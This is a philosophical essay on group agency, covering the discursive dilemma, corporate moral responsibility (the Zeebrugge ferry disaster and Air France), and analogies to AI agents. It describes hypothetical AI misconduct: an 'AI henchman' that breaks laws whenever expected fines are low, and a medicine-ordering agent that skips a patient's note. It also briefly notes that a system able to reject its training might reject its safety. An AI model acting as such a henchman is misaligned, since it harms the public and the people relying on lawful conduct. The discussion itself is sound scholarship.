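Each judge is consistent, but the majority is inconsistent because it accepts that there was a contract and that the defendant breached it, yet denies that the defendant is liable. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed this in the 1980s in work on how courts decide. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), List and Pettit treat it as a problem for any group that has to answer connected questions, and call it the *discursive dilemma*.

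If the judges vote only on the premises and the court draws the conclusion from those votes, the defendant loses although two of the three judges think he should win. If they vote only on the conclusion, he wins, but the court can't give the majority's views on *p* and *q* as its reasons. The court could also keep the majority's conclusion and overrule the majority on one of the premises. Whichever it chooses, it has to override a majority on something or contradict itself.

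An organisation can make a decision that all its members oppose. List and Pettit imagine three workers who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to buy it if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different one of these conditions, so each opposes the purchase. But two of the three workers accept each condition. If they vote on the conditions separately, the company will buy the guard even though all three owners think it shouldn't.

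The votes can take place on different days. A political party might announce in January that it will cut taxes, and in June that it will spend more on defence, each time after a majority vote. In September it has to decide whether to cut spending on everything else. A majority may oppose that, and the three majorities may consist of different people. The party must then either go against its members' current view or retract one of its public announcements. An organisation that other people rely on will face such conflicts regularly, because its earlier decisions limit what it can consistently decide later.

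### The impossibility theorem

A better voting rule would not solve the problem. List and Pettit proved that no rule for turning the members' judgements into the group's judgements can do all of the following, if the group has at least two members and has to judge *p*, *q*, "*p* and *q*" and the negation of "*p* and *q*":

- It works for any combination of views that the members might hold, as long as each member's own views are rational (*universal domain*).
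- It gives every member the same weight, so that it makes no difference who holds which view (*anonymity*).
- It treats all propositions alike, so that the group's answer on each depends only on the members' answers on that one, and in the same way every time (*systematicity*).
- It gives the group rational views. The group accepts either each proposition or its negation, never accepts both, and accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted.

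The votes of A, B and C prove the result for groups of three. Two judges accept *p*, two accept *q*, and two (B and C) accept "not both *p* and *q*". Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of supporters counts, so the rule has to treat these three propositions the same way. If the group accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, its rejection of "not both" means it has to accept "*p* and *q*", which contradicts its rejection of *p*. The proof doesn't assume that the majority wins, so it also rules out two-thirds rules and even rule by the minority. One can construct similar votes for any larger group.

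Real groups avoid the problem by giving something up. They may talk until their members agree more closely, which helps if people end up ordered along a single left-to-right line, because the majority's views are then those of the person in the middle. They may let one person decide, as companies to some extent let their directors do. They may give some questions priority, as the court does when it votes on the premises and derives the verdict. Or they may take no view on a question when too few members support any answer. List and Pettit report that with *k* questions a group stays consistent if it accepts only what more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members support. For the three questions before the court, that means more than two thirds, so all three judges would have to agree. The court could not decide the case, because its judges are not unanimous on any of the questions.

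The theorem matters for group agency because it shows that a group required to be rational on connected questions can't, in general, match its members' views on each question. The members' views and the group's rules together still fix the group's view, a relation philosophers call *supervenience*.

A second court also votes on the premises. One of its judges says yes to every question, and the other two say no to every question. The judges' votes on liability are again one yes and two noes, but this court rejects both premises and finds for the defendant, whereas the first found against him. To work out what either court holds about liability, one therefore has to know its judges' opinions on the premises and the rule that combines them, not just their opinions about liability. List and Pettit mean this when they write in *Group Agency* that a group agent must develop "a mind of its own".

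That phrase overstates what the theorem proves. The court's verdict follows from six votes by a rule that a clerk could apply by hand. The theorem does rule out one simple reduction, on which "the court thinks the defendant is liable" just means that most of the judges think so, but there may be other reductions.

*How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) suggests that the group's belief in a proposition may depend on the members' attitudes to that same proposition after all, if those attitudes are weaker than personal belief. Judges B and C do not believe that the defendant is liable, but they may well accept it as what the court will now hold. The judges are then unanimous in what they accept, and the court's view matches theirs on each proposition. This seems a fair description of how outvoted judges behave, but it may not explain much, because B and C accept the verdict only once the rule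 has produced it. They accept this verdict and not the opposite one because of the votes on the premises.

### Whether group belief is only shorthand

Some philosophers would accept the theorem but still deny that group agents exist. Kirk Ludwig, who wrote two books on collective action (2016 and 2017), interprets statements about what groups do as statements about several people. "The sailors raised the mast" is true if the mast was raised and each sailor contributed to raising it. It does not require a further agent called the crew. For companies and states, Ludwig adds the idea of a proxy. When a spokeswoman announces a merger, the company has announced it, because the people involved accept an arrangement under which her words count as the company's announcement.

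On this reading, the case of the three judges involves only three people with beliefs, a rule they all accept, and a verdict. Saying that the court "believes" there was a contract means that the judges have used that rule to settle what they will treat as true in their official work.

The realist's best reply is probably that the court's view can persist after the judges whose votes produced it have left. The ruling may still bind the court thirty years later, when A, B and C have all retired and their successors privately think the case was wrongly decided. Ludwig could answer that the ruling stays in force because the present judges accept a duty to follow precedent. Both sides can agree on these facts. They disagree about whether a stable pattern that can guide action is enough for belief, or whether belief needs something that only individual people have.

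Spiegel bases a similar scepticism on the work of the psychologist Michael Tomasello. When chimpanzees hunt monkeys together, each seems to want the prey for itself, and they try to grab it from one another once it is caught. They coordinate much as people do when they run to the same shelter in a storm. Early humans learned to hunt with a shared goal, and each hunter had a part and knew the others' parts. Much later, people came to share norms with strangers from the same culture. Tomasello sometimes calls the result a "we" or a plural agent, but Spiegel reads this as convenient shorthand for individuals who synchronise their intentions.

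Spiegel objects most strongly to how List and Pettit use the theorem. If a group can't combine its members' views into a consistent whole, one might simply say that it has failed to form a common view, or relax the conditions until it succeeds. List and Pettit instead bring in a group mind, and compare its relation to the members with the relation of a person's mind to their neurons. But we need an account of how minds depend on brains because we have independent grounds for thinking that people have minds, whereas the existence of group minds is what is in dispute. Spiegel also rejects the further argument that we need group agents to hold anyone responsible for what companies do.

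The point about neurons seems right. The analogy explains how a group mind could depend on its members without being identical to them, but it is no evidence that there is one. That evidence has to come from the indispensability argument, with any weaknesses it has. The theory of synchronised individuals is weaker for firms, because it works best where people share a goal. Spiegel holds that the members of any group must share at least the wish, perhaps unspoken, to belong to it. But an agency cleaner at a bank may hardly care which company she is in, and two of the bank's departments may be working against each other. A rival can still predict how the bank will set its interest rates by asking what the bank wants and knows.

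Even if the sceptics are right, Air France could still have had a duty in the sense that the people who ran it had to make sure, between them, that pilots' reports reached the training department. The law could go on calling this the airline's duty, but the airline would not owe it as an agent in its own right.

### Group agents as a kind of artificial intelligence

List thinks of a group agent as an AI system whose hardware is people and their procedures rather than electronics. The idea builds on the logician Rohit Parikh's term "social software" for voting systems and other social procedures. The three-judge court fits this description quite well. Its rule is a short program that takes three votes on *p* and three on *q*, finds the majority on each, and returns "liable" if both are yes. The judges supply the inputs and also carry out the steps.

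An organisation can literally be an agent only if agency can exist in different materials. *Functionalists* in the philosophy of mind hold that it can, because they think what something does makes it a belief or a goal. Suppose a shop is running out of flour, and this information is in the owner's head, in a database, or in a note passed between managers. If in each case the information combines with the aim of keeping the shelves full and leads to an order for more flour, a functionalist can count all three as the same belief in different materials.

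Someone who rejects functionalism will reject the comparison too. The philosopher John Searle argued that running a program is never enough for understanding, however good the results. On that view, a database has no beliefs about flour, and a company has none beyond those of its staff. Even if functionalism is true, calling companies a kind of AI means only that the same three conditions apply to companies and machines. A particular AI system still has to meet those conditions to be an agent.

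One way to check whether something is an agent is to take what Daniel Dennett calls the *intentional stance*, which means treating it as if it had beliefs and goals and seeing whether this lets us predict what it does. This works for people, animals and firms, but not for volcanoes, which we predict better from physical laws. Dennett holds that anything we can usefully predict this way is an agent. List considers successful prediction good evidence of agency but not agency itself, because an agent must actually have the states that the three conditions describe.

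List's distinction is important for systems trained on human writing. List expects anything that we can interpret as an agent to do well in a suitable version of Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for an intelligent agent, and expects anything that does well to be interpretable as an agent. But a language model has learned from text in which people say what they want and believe, so it would talk like someone with wants and beliefs whether or not it had any. Its conversation is therefore weak evidence of agency, and its behaviour on a task is better evidence. Suppose that a user asks an AI agent to book a hotel room for under 100 euros. The hotel's website is down, so the agent tries a booking service, finds that the price has gone up, and looks for another hotel. We can predict this behaviour from a goal and changing information, and it would be hard to predict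 in any other way. On that evidence, a capable AI agent meets the three conditions, at least for as long as the task lasts. Its goal came from the user, but that doesn't rule out agency, since employees also get many of their goals from an employer.

List argues that an AI system can be shown to be an agent distinct from its makers without a theorem like the one about groups. A referee of List's paper had pointed out that nobody has such a theorem for AI systems, which might seem to make the claim weaker for them. The theorem about groups answers the suspicion that a group's attitudes are nothing more than its members' own, which arises because the members' attitudes and the group's rules fix the group's attitudes. The suspicion doesn't arise for an AI system, because its makers' attitudes influence its states but do not fix them. Two teams of engineers with exactly the same beliefs and hopes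 could run the same training program from different random starting values and end up with systems that behave differently. List compares the makers to parents, who do a great deal to shape a child but are not the ones acting when the grown child acts.

An AI system's states depend completely on its parameters, its inputs and the computations it runs. But a parameter has no beliefs or goals, so the system contains no other agent to whom one could attribute its actions. For the same reason, the sceptics' arguments about groups don't carry over to AI. Ludwig and Spiegel attribute a company's actions to the people in it, and an AI system has no people in it. One could consistently hold that Air France is not an agent and that a piece of software is, but the case for the software could not then rest on the corporate precedent.

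Being distinct from its makers does not by itself make something an agent. A hurricane, for example, is independent of everybody's attitudes but is not an agent. Some machines do little except carry out one person's decisions from moment to moment. List sets aside remotely piloted drones for this reason, and an AI agent whose user has to approve every step is closer to such a drone than to the hotel-booking agent.

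The theorem becomes relevant again when several AI agents decide together, since it does not require the voters to be human. Suppose a shop grants a refund if the product was faulty, the warranty was still running and the customer did not cause the fault, and has three agents decide each condition by majority vote. If each agent doubts a different condition, as the three workers did about the electrocution guard, the shop will pay a refund that every agent would have refused.

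## Whether an organisation can be responsible for breaking its duties

Even if companies are agents, they may not be open to blame. A cat that knocks over a jug to get at the milk meets List and Pettit's three conditions for agency, but nobody thinks the cat did wrong. Philosophers who think companies can deserve blame often start with the example of a shipwreck.

On 6 March 1987 the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sailed from Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open. Water flooded the car deck and the ship capsized, killing 193 people according to the British government's summary, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*. The assistant bosun, who was supposed to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The chief officer had left the deck without seeing them closed, and the captain had no warning light on the bridge to show that they were open. Managers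 on shore had turned down captains' requests for one. A public inquiry blamed the company as well as the crew, and List quotes a description of the company as "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom.

After the 1987 British ferry disaster, an inquest jury returned verdicts of unlawful killing in 187 cases, according to *History of corporate manslaughter*. Prosecutors then charged the ferry company and seven individuals with manslaughter. The judge rejected the company's argument that only a human being could commit manslaughter, but the trial collapsed in October 1990. The Los Angeles Times' *Manslaughter Trial in ’87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses* reported that the judge found too little evidence to convict the company or five of the individuals, including the captain. The prosecution then dropped its case against the other two, the chief officer and the assistant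 bosun. The case against the company failed because prosecutors could not attribute the acts of negligence to any one person who was its "controlling mind".

In 2007, Pettit used the ferry disaster to argue that companies themselves can be responsible. The combined faults of the sleeping crewman, the officers and the managers seem too small for what happened. The collapse of the trial is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because it was partly due to a rule about whose guilt counts as a company's. A court without that rule might have convicted the company, and we can morally blame the managers for refusing the warning light whether or not a court did. Pettit's argument also depends on the claim that even a complete and fair account of the individuals' faults would leave something out.

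### Responsibility gaps

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, writing about military robots in 2019, gave a definition of what would be left out. In List's version, there is a *responsibility gap* when

1. a "merely minimal agent", meaning something that can act but that we do not treat as responsible, does X;
2. nobody else is fully responsible for X; and
3. a normal human being who did X would have been responsible for it.

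The ferry company arguably fits, if none of its people was fully responsible. It sent a ship to sea with the doors open, and the court did not hold the company responsible. If one man had owned the ferry, refused to pay for a warning light and then sailed without checking the doors, he would have been fully responsible.

Suppose an AI agent orders medicines for a hospital. Its developer tested it on thousands of past orders, the hospital checked its work every week, and a regulator inspected both. When a drug runs out one night, the agent orders a substitute without opening a note in a patient's file that rules it out, and the patient dies. A human pharmacist who skipped the note would be to blame. If the agent cannot be blamed, and everyone else was as careful as could be expected, there is a gap in responsibility here too.

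Whether a harm leaves a gap in responsibility depends a lot on whether everyone really was careful. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that the makers of learning machines cannot predict what the machines will do, and so cannot be responsible for it. List denies that unpredictability alone is an excuse, which seems right. A hospital that puts a system it cannot predict in charge of medicines may be to blame for taking that risk. There is a true gap only when the risk was worth taking and the harm happened anyway.

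List sorts the people who may share responsibility by what they did. Some carried out the act knowingly and willingly, some authorised it as owners, directors or regulators, and some designed the organisation or the machine. A ferry's deckhand, board and founders might each bear some responsibility, but their shares may not add up to the responsibility we would assign to a single careless owner.

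List warns that the company is not necessarily responsible for the rest. A hurricane can do enormous damage for which hardly any human being is responsible, and that does not make the hurricane responsible. Using a gap at Zeebrugge to prove that the company was responsible would also contradict the definition, which counts something as a gap only if the agent is not responsible.

Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, go further and call the idea of a responsibility shortfall confused, because it treats responsibility as a quantity that every bad event produces and that somebody has to receive. They are right that some terrible events are nobody's fault, but a defender of corporate responsibility can agree and use the shortfall only as a reason to look more closely at the company. Whether the company was responsible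 then depends on what it was able to do.

### Being fit to be held responsible

Blame requires moral judgement, information and control. List adapts these three conditions from Pettit and calls an entity that meets them *fit to be held responsible*. On List's account, the entity must respond to its moral judgements as well as make them. The first condition excludes animals and simple robots. The second excuses someone whom others have kept in ignorance, and the third excuses someone who had no real choice.

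A well-organised company seems to meet all three. It may have an ethics committee that can rule that a plan is wrong, a compliance department that gathers the facts, and managers who can stop the plan. The ferry company is a harder case because, if it was as sloppy as the inquiry thought, it may have had no procedure for noticing that its ships sailed with open doors. But it would be perverse for a company to have a better excuse the worse it was run.

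Pettit argues in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation* that companies are fit to be held responsible, as any conversable agent is, because they are conversable agents themselves. A conversable agent is one we can argue with about reasons. It can say what it believes and intends, and others can hold it to what it has said.

Pettit explains the idea through the excuses that people give up when they speak for themselves. If Anna says that her brother intends to come to a party and he stays at home, she can say that he changed his mind or that she misread him. If she says "I intend to come" and doesn't, she can still say that she changed her mind, but it would be odd to say that she misread herself. If she promises to come, she gives up both excuses, which makes her words riskier for her and therefore more useful to other people. Companies do the same through their authorised spokespeople.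 Once the right officers have signed a loan agreement, unhappy shareholders cannot claim that the officers were wrong about what the company intended, because the signatures settled that.

The second premise depends on what blame is for. When we blame a person, we appeal to reasons we expect her to recognise, and we hold her to standards she has accepted, either explicitly or by not objecting. This differs from training a dog with rewards and scoldings, and people resent it when someone openly tries to condition them. According to Pettit, anyone we can address through such reasons and standards is fit to be held responsible, unless something such as ignorance or coercion interfered on that occasion.

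A company might reply that it cannot make moral judgements. Pettit thinks it would then contradict itself, because it needs the concepts of right and wrong to make that claim. It might say instead that it can judge but cannot control its staff. Pettit answers that it can usually set up whatever monitoring it lacks, so missing procedures might excuse its first or second failure but not a long series of them. This answer applies to the sloppy ferry company, which could have installed a light.

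The reply about monitoring is the better of the two. A language model can easily produce the sentence "I cannot make moral judgements", and nobody would take that as proof that it can make them. The same sentence from a company is more persuasive evidence of moral understanding, but only because we already have other evidence that people in the company understand it. Pettit's argument is open to the objection that the company's understanding comes from those people.

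Pettit also contrasts companies with robots, which he calls "mute". That description no longer fits AI agents, many of which will explain and defend what they have done. But conversability also requires that an agent's words bind its later conduct. A company's members have a strong reason to stand by its promises, since otherwise nobody would lend to it. If an AI agent promises to pay a supplier on Friday and its user deletes its memory on Thursday, nothing about the agent now makes the payment more likely. A developer could quite easily give it a lasting memory, but it is less clear how to give it a reason to care about its reputation.

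*Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* objects that none of this shows that an organisation is a moral agent as well as an agent. A chess computer "intends" to answer an opening move, and Dennett observes that a small fire under an apple tree in late autumn can make the tree blossom by tricking it into "thinking" it is spring, but neither the computer nor the tree is to blame for anything. List and Pettit can make a group's judgements rational by building logic into its voting rules, but the article denies that morality can be built in the same way. If engineers programmed a robot never to steal, the rule would describe how the robot behaves without giving it a standard for how it *ought* to behave, and the robot would not be regulating its own conduct.

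This is a good objection to anyone who thinks a list of forbidden acts is enough, but List holds that a self-driving car would need to assess situations that no list could cover. Companies also do more than follow fixed rules, since a board can decide that the company's code of conduct is wrong and rewrite it. The article's stricter requirements, which include self-consciousness and free will, would exclude companies anyway, but a defender of corporate responsibility need not accept them. The weak point is practical, because it is hard to tell whether a company has judged its conduct or only filed a form saying it has.

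### Blaming only the people who acted

The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez argued in 1983 that corporations are not morally responsible for anything they do, because blame belongs to the people who bring an act about. A company can act only through people. If we blame the company, the people who acted may escape blame, and a fine will hurt cleaners and shareholders who had no part in it. Velasquez also feared that treating a company as a large person with a mind would make it easier to sacrifice its members to its interests. The legal scholar John Hasnas adds that threatening to punish a whole group may well make its members police one another, but he objects that collective punishment has always worked this way and is unjust.

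Pettit replies that we can blame both the employee and the company. An employee who negligently lets contaminated food leave the factory could have refused to follow a bad procedure, and the company could have had a better one. Often the employee has a reasonable excuse. He may not have known the effects, may have followed a practice that everyone took for granted, or may have feared losing his job. If we accept such excuses and blame only individuals, people can use a company to do harm at little risk to themselves. Bhargava and Velasquez answer that anyone who sets up a company for that purpose is to blame for doing so. But this doesn't apply to the founders of an honest ferry line that became careless over twenty years.

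Velasquez's view is most convincing when a company acts, such as by dumping waste, because somebody must have done the dumping. It is less convincing about omissions, such as Air France's failure to connect its pilots' reports to its training. Making that connection may not have been any manager's job, and it was up to the airline to assign it.

Punishing a company can harm people who did nothing wrong. This worry is serious, but it concerns what we do after blaming the company, and a critic can blame a ferry line without fining it. A company that loses an ordinary contract lawsuit also passes the cost on to innocent people.

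Bhargava and Velasquez develop the point about control into a dilemma. If the members who carried out a bad act are responsible for it, they argue, then the company had no choice, because its members put their own beliefs and intentions into it. The company is like a man whose brain an evil neuroscientist has altered so that he has to commit a crime, and like him it has an excuse. If none of the members is responsible, it still does not follow that the company is. When someone has sprayed "ugly" on a painting in a museum and nobody can find the culprit, that does not prove that a particular visitor did it, even one who hated the painting.

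The neuroscientist is a poor model for many corporate decisions, because he knows what he wants and arranges for it to happen. All three workers in the electrocution guard case opposed their company's purchase, so none of them can have planted the intention to make it. The comparison fits Mary Inc. much better, since Mary decides everything the company does.

The other half of the dilemma is more troublesome. A group's bad intention does not make it blameworthy unless the intention causes the act in the right way. Bhargava and Velasquez imagine a Mafia boss who plans to shoot an enemy at a wedding. Before he can, the toddler in his arms kills the man with a real gun that someone gave the child by accident. The boss wanted the man dead but is not guilty of this murder. Similarly, a company may be reckless about safety and yet suffer an accident that its recklessness did not cause. A defender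 of corporate responsibility therefore has to trace the harm back through the company's decisions, which is often possible. At Zeebrugge, the refusal to install a light left the captain without a warning that might have stopped him.

Bhargava and Velasquez also object that theories of corporate responsibility do not allow for excuses. If a foreign government had planted a saboteur in BP who caused an oil spill, BP would not be to blame, and they think the theories cannot explain why. But Pettit's conditions seem to explain it. If BP had vetted its staff properly and had no way of finding out about the saboteur, it lacked the knowledge and control that blame requires. A careful employer whose trusted bookkeeper turns out to be a thief has much the same excuse.

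### Where an agent's values come from

Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argued in 2019 against holding robots or organisations responsible because of how such agents came to be the way they are. Someone who acts on values that a brainwasher installed overnight is not responsible for the result, however well she can now reason about those values. A robot gets all its values from engineers, so on this view it could have every ability that moral agency requires and still not be responsible. Mäkelä had argued in 2007 that collective agents are "too much at the mercy" of their members to be blamed fairly.

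If this objection is right, the first premise of the argument from precedent is false for moral responsibility. Companies would still have legal duties and pay damages, but there would be no example of a morally responsible agent that is not human. The objection would also apply directly to AI systems, so finding a better precedent would not help.

One reply is that people do not choose their first values either. List's comparison with parents is useful because an adult is responsible for what she does even though her parents shaped her. Upbringing may differ from brainwashing in that a child gradually becomes able to examine what she was taught and reject some of it. Organisations differ a good deal in this ability. A company whose founder still controls every vote can hardly reject the founder's aims, whereas an old charity may have changed its purpose several times since its founders died.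 The matching test for an AI system would be whether it can criticise the values it got from training, and whether its criticism ever changes what it does. But few developers would want a system to pass that test too easily, because a system that can reject its training might reject the parts that make it safe.

### Guilt

Another objection is that a company feels no guilt. The directors may be ashamed of what the ferry line did, but the company itself is not. Many philosophers think that blaming someone is partly inviting them to feel guilty, and that anything that cannot feel guilt cannot be a full moral agent.

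In *Corporate Crocodile Tears?* (2017), Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess respond to this objection by arguing that at least some companies can have reactive attitudes of their own, including guilt. A person who feels guilty accepts that she did wrong, wants to make up for it and is less inclined to do it again. Björnsson and Hess argue that a company can have a stable state that plays the same role. For example, it may conclude that its safety policy was wrong, pay the victims, change the policy, and still treat the episode as a reason for caution long after the managers involved have left.

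Anyone who thinks that guilt has to hurt will reject the functional answer, since it is hard to see what in a company could hurt apart from its staff. The answer is still useful, because we can use it to decide which behaviour to look for. A burdensome change that the agent keeps up when nobody is checking would be better evidence of guilt than compensation or an apology. Air France compensated families while denying that it had committed any criminal fault, so its payments were no sign of guilt. An apology is not enough either, particularly from a language model.

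Bhargava and Velasquez doubt that punishing an AI system would have any point. When a court fines a company, someone suffers, usually the shareholders. But they compare infecting a self-driving car with a virus because it killed a pedestrian to shooting arrows into the sky to punish it for a tornado. If the aim of punishment is to make someone suffer, they are right about systems that cannot suffer. On Pettit's view, however, the aim is to change what the agent does next, and retraining a car can do that. Retraining would make just as much sense, though, if nobody had blamed the car.

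### Whether the corporate case helps with machines

Bhargava and Velasquez wrote mainly to test the analogy between companies and AI. They examined the usual moral arguments for and against blaming companies and concluded that each was mistaken or did not carry over to AI. For example, some argue that punishing a company will make shareholders watch the board, and others object that it harms innocent members, but an AI system has no shareholders or members. For the same reason, it cannot offer the excuse that its members forced it to act. Bhargava and Velasquez therefore think it may be easier to argue directly that AI systems can be responsible than to argue first that companies can.

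They illustrate the difference with a mortgage-approval program written by a racist programmer, which goes on discriminating after he has given up his racism. If all the members of a racist group gave up theirs, they say, the group would change too. But groups don't always change with their members. A bank might go on refusing loans in certain districts because of a forty-year-old scoring rule, although none of its present staff is racist or knows why the rule exists. The staff could repeal the rule, just as an engineer with access to the mortgage program could change it.

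Their conclusion is sound about the reasons for blame, since an argument about shareholders cannot be applied to software. But List mostly uses companies to support a more modest claim, that something other than a human being can meet the three conditions. If even one company meets them, human beings are not the only things that can be responsible. Finding out whether a particular AI system meets them would require studying that system.

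### Licensing only what can answer for its acts

List proposes that regulators let a powerful organisation operate where the stakes are high only if its structure makes it fit to be held responsible. They could also require it to have assets or insurance. The sloppy ferry line would have had to fix its procedures before it could carry passengers. High-stakes AI systems would have to meet the same requirement unless their legal representatives took full responsibility for them. List wants to stop people from delegating a risky decision to a machine and then saying that "the algorithm did it".

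Developers might make a system fit to be held responsible by programming moral rules into it or by training it on many examples of good decisions. Rules are easier to check in advance, but hardly anyone can write down all of morality. Training may come closer to human judgement but is harder to verify. List also supports an "ethical black box", which would record a system's inputs and internal states as a flight recorder does. Where making a system responsible is unrealistic, its owner or operator would be strictly liable, as food companies are for some of the harm they cause.

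Michael Da Silva's reply, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, criticises both options. It argues that requiring moral AI is too onerous, because nobody may be able to build it, and banning other AI in the meantime would sacrifice its benefits. Doctors and hospitals injure and misdiagnose many patients. If a diagnostic program makes fewer mistakes, it would be strange to forbid it because it cannot reason about ethics, when a regulator can test it and withdraw it if it does badly. Da Silva also points out that if the developer holds the money an AI system would use to pay compensation, the arrangement is just ordinary corporate responsibility.

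The point about diagnosis is persuasive for a program that reads scans. It is weaker for an AI agent with wide discretion, because a regulator cannot test the agent on every kind of decision it may face. Da Silva describes AI that can reason at all as still largely conceptual, which is out of date. But a system that reasons well about ethics in a test may not act on its reasoning elsewhere, and List's first condition requires both the reasoning and the action.

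Da Silva objects to the second option because strict liability creates "too much responsibility". The problem arose because no human was fully responsible for the harm, so it seems unfair to solve it by making one person pay for everything. In companies, certain people at least agreed to take on such a role. But when a medical program keeps learning after it is sold, the programmers and the hospital may both lack control over what it becomes. Da Silva would rather compensate patients through a no-fault insurance scheme, which pays them without finding anyone liable. He adds that strict liability normally covers much smaller harms than, say, a mistaken military strike.

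The charge of unfairness partly confuses liability with blame. An airline's strict liability for a passenger's death doesn't imply that the airline is to blame, and its insurer spreads the cost. Strict liability also applies to large harms, since treaties from the 1960s impose it on the operators of nuclear power stations. A no-fault scheme also needs funding. If taxpayers fund it, developers lose a reason to be careful. If developers pay premiums that rise with the harm their systems do, the scheme is quite close to what List proposed.

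A referee of List's paper suggested that the person or company using an AI agent for its own purposes should be liable. The law of negligence judges conduct by an objective standard, so an AI agent could act unreasonably without being a moral agent. Its user would be liable much as an employer is for an employee. The hospital would then have to compensate the dead patient's family for the wrong medicine even if its own checks had been faultless.

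## Whether corporations owe obedience to the law or only pay its penalties

Even if a company can be responsible for breaking a legal duty, it may be unclear what the duty requires. On one view, a law with a fine attached gives the company a choice between following the rule and paying to break it. Managers should, on this view, treat the fine as a business cost, like the price of steel. On the other view, the company must follow the rule, and the fine is only the penalty for breaking it.

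Suppose a factory could earn 10 million euros by dumping waste that it has a legal duty to treat. The fine is 30 million, and the chance of getting caught is 20 per cent. The expected fine is 0.2 × 30 = 6 million, so the factory can expect to gain 10 − 6 = 4 million. If the fine is only a price, the managers should dump the waste unless the fine rises above 50 million or the chance of getting caught rises above one third. Even if the factory also had to hand over its illegal profits when caught, it could still expect to gain 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 million. If the factory has a duty to obey the law, it should treat the waste regardless of these sums, even if nobody could ever find out.

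The two views often give the same advice. If inspectors catch 60 per cent of dumpers, the expected fine is 18 million, and a manager who cares only about profit will treat the waste too. The philosopher Robert Hughes notes in *Breaking the Law Under Competitive Pressure* that legal philosophers typically call such behaviour merely complying with the law, rather than obeying it.

### The fine as a price

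The best-known statement of the price view is in Easterbrook and Fischel (1982), *Antitrust Suits by Targets of Tender Offers*. When a company receives a hostile bid, its managers sometimes sue the bidder under antitrust law. Easterbrook and Fischel argued that such managers are defending their own positions, and that they are not free to pursue their own ideas of the public interest at investors' expense. In footnotes that the law professor Alan Palmiter (2011) quotes in *Duty of Obedience*, they added that managers have no general obligation to avoid breaking regulatory laws when it is profitable to break them, and that managers "not only may but also should violate the rules when it is profitable".

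Elhauge (2005), in *Sacrificing Corporate Profits in the Public Interest*, describes and rejects the economic reasoning behind such views. According to this reasoning, managers should maximise profit because legal penalties make up for any harm a business does, or at least could. If the dumped waste does 6 million of damage, the expected fine is also 6 million. The factory gains 10 million, its neighbours lose 6 million, and a manager who treated the waste would have lost 4 million overall.

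This reasoning fails if the fine is too low. If the damage is 25 million, the factory can still expect to gain 4 million, but the factory and its neighbours together lose 15 million. With a 20 per cent chance of detection, the fine would have to be 125 million to match the damage, which a factory with less than that could not pay. Real fines often have little to do with the harm done. Air France's fine over flight 447 comes to less than 1,000 euros for each person who died. The families received compensation separately, but nobody could sensibly treat the fine as the price of permission to leave pilots untrained.

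The price view is more plausible for minor rules. Palmiter gives the example of a delivery company that double-parks its vans because it has decided that prompt service is worth the fines and the traffic delays. Palmiter thinks people and companies can't avoid such calculations in a heavily regulated society. He would have courts tolerate them but condemn a company that defies a clear and compelling legal command. This is a sensible compromise, though managers will be tempted to see whatever they want to do as a minor violation.

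O'Keefe and colleagues connect the two views to older ideas in legal theory. In 1897 the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes advised anyone who wanted to know the law to look at it as a "bad man" would, caring only about its material consequences. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart later described an "internal point of view", from which people accept a rule as a standard for their own conduct. O'Keefe and colleagues call an AI agent with the bad man's attitude an "AI henchman". It follows a law only if it expects a violation to cost the person it works for more than it brings in. Given the factory's figures, a henchman would arrange the dumping. Managers make such calculations now and then, but an AI agent could make one for every rule that applies to every order it places, so a small gap in enforcement could lead to many violations.

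### Which view corporate law takes

Much of American company law comes from Delaware, whose statute lets people form a corporation for "any lawful business or purposes". O'Keefe and colleagues see this as one way in which companies are "law following by design", along with directors' duties and courts' power to dissolve a company that keeps breaking the law. The statute's wording alone doesn't settle whether companies must obey the law or only pay the penalties for breaking it, because a company with a lawful purpose, such as delivering parcels, can still double-park every day.

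Courts once held that a corporation had no authority to do anything illegal, however profitable, under the doctrine of *ultra vires* (Latin for "beyond the powers"). In 1909 a New York court held the directors of an amusement park personally liable for hush money the company had paid to avoid prosecution for opening on Sundays. A 1946 textbook still listed obedience first among directors' duties, ahead of care and loyalty.

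Palmiter describes how this duty then disappeared from the textbooks. Some courts and commentators adopted a "net-loss rule", under which directors who allowed an illegal act were liable to the company only if it lost more than it gained from the act. Under this rule, the factory's directors would owe the company nothing if nobody discovered the dumping. If inspectors discovered it, the directors might have to pay the company 20 million, the difference between the fine and the earnings. The rule fits the price view closely, because it makes directors liable for losing the company money, not for breaking the law.

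The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers, judges and professors that drafts influential summaries of the law, took the opposite position. The principles of corporate governance it drew up in the 1980s require a company to "act within the boundaries set by law", citing a moral norm of obedience. Under a newer version, which the institute's members approved on 18 May 2022, a corporation's objective is to increase its economic value "within the boundaries of the law" (reproduced in CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022). A manager who follows this rule asks which options are legal before asking which is most profitable.

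The Delaware Supreme Court addressed law-breaking in a 2006 case about severance pay. Disney's shareholders had sued over the payment to Michael Ovitz, whom the company had hired as its president in 1995 and dismissed the next year. A Delaware company may excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for bad faith, so the court had to define bad faith. It approved a list of examples, including acting "with the intent to violate applicable positive law". The directors won, and this example did not affect the result because the dispute was about pay rather than any plan to break the law. The court also distinguished bad faith from disloyalty in the traditional sense, in which directors put their own interests before the company's. Palmiter notes that the court soon reclassified good faith as part of loyalty.

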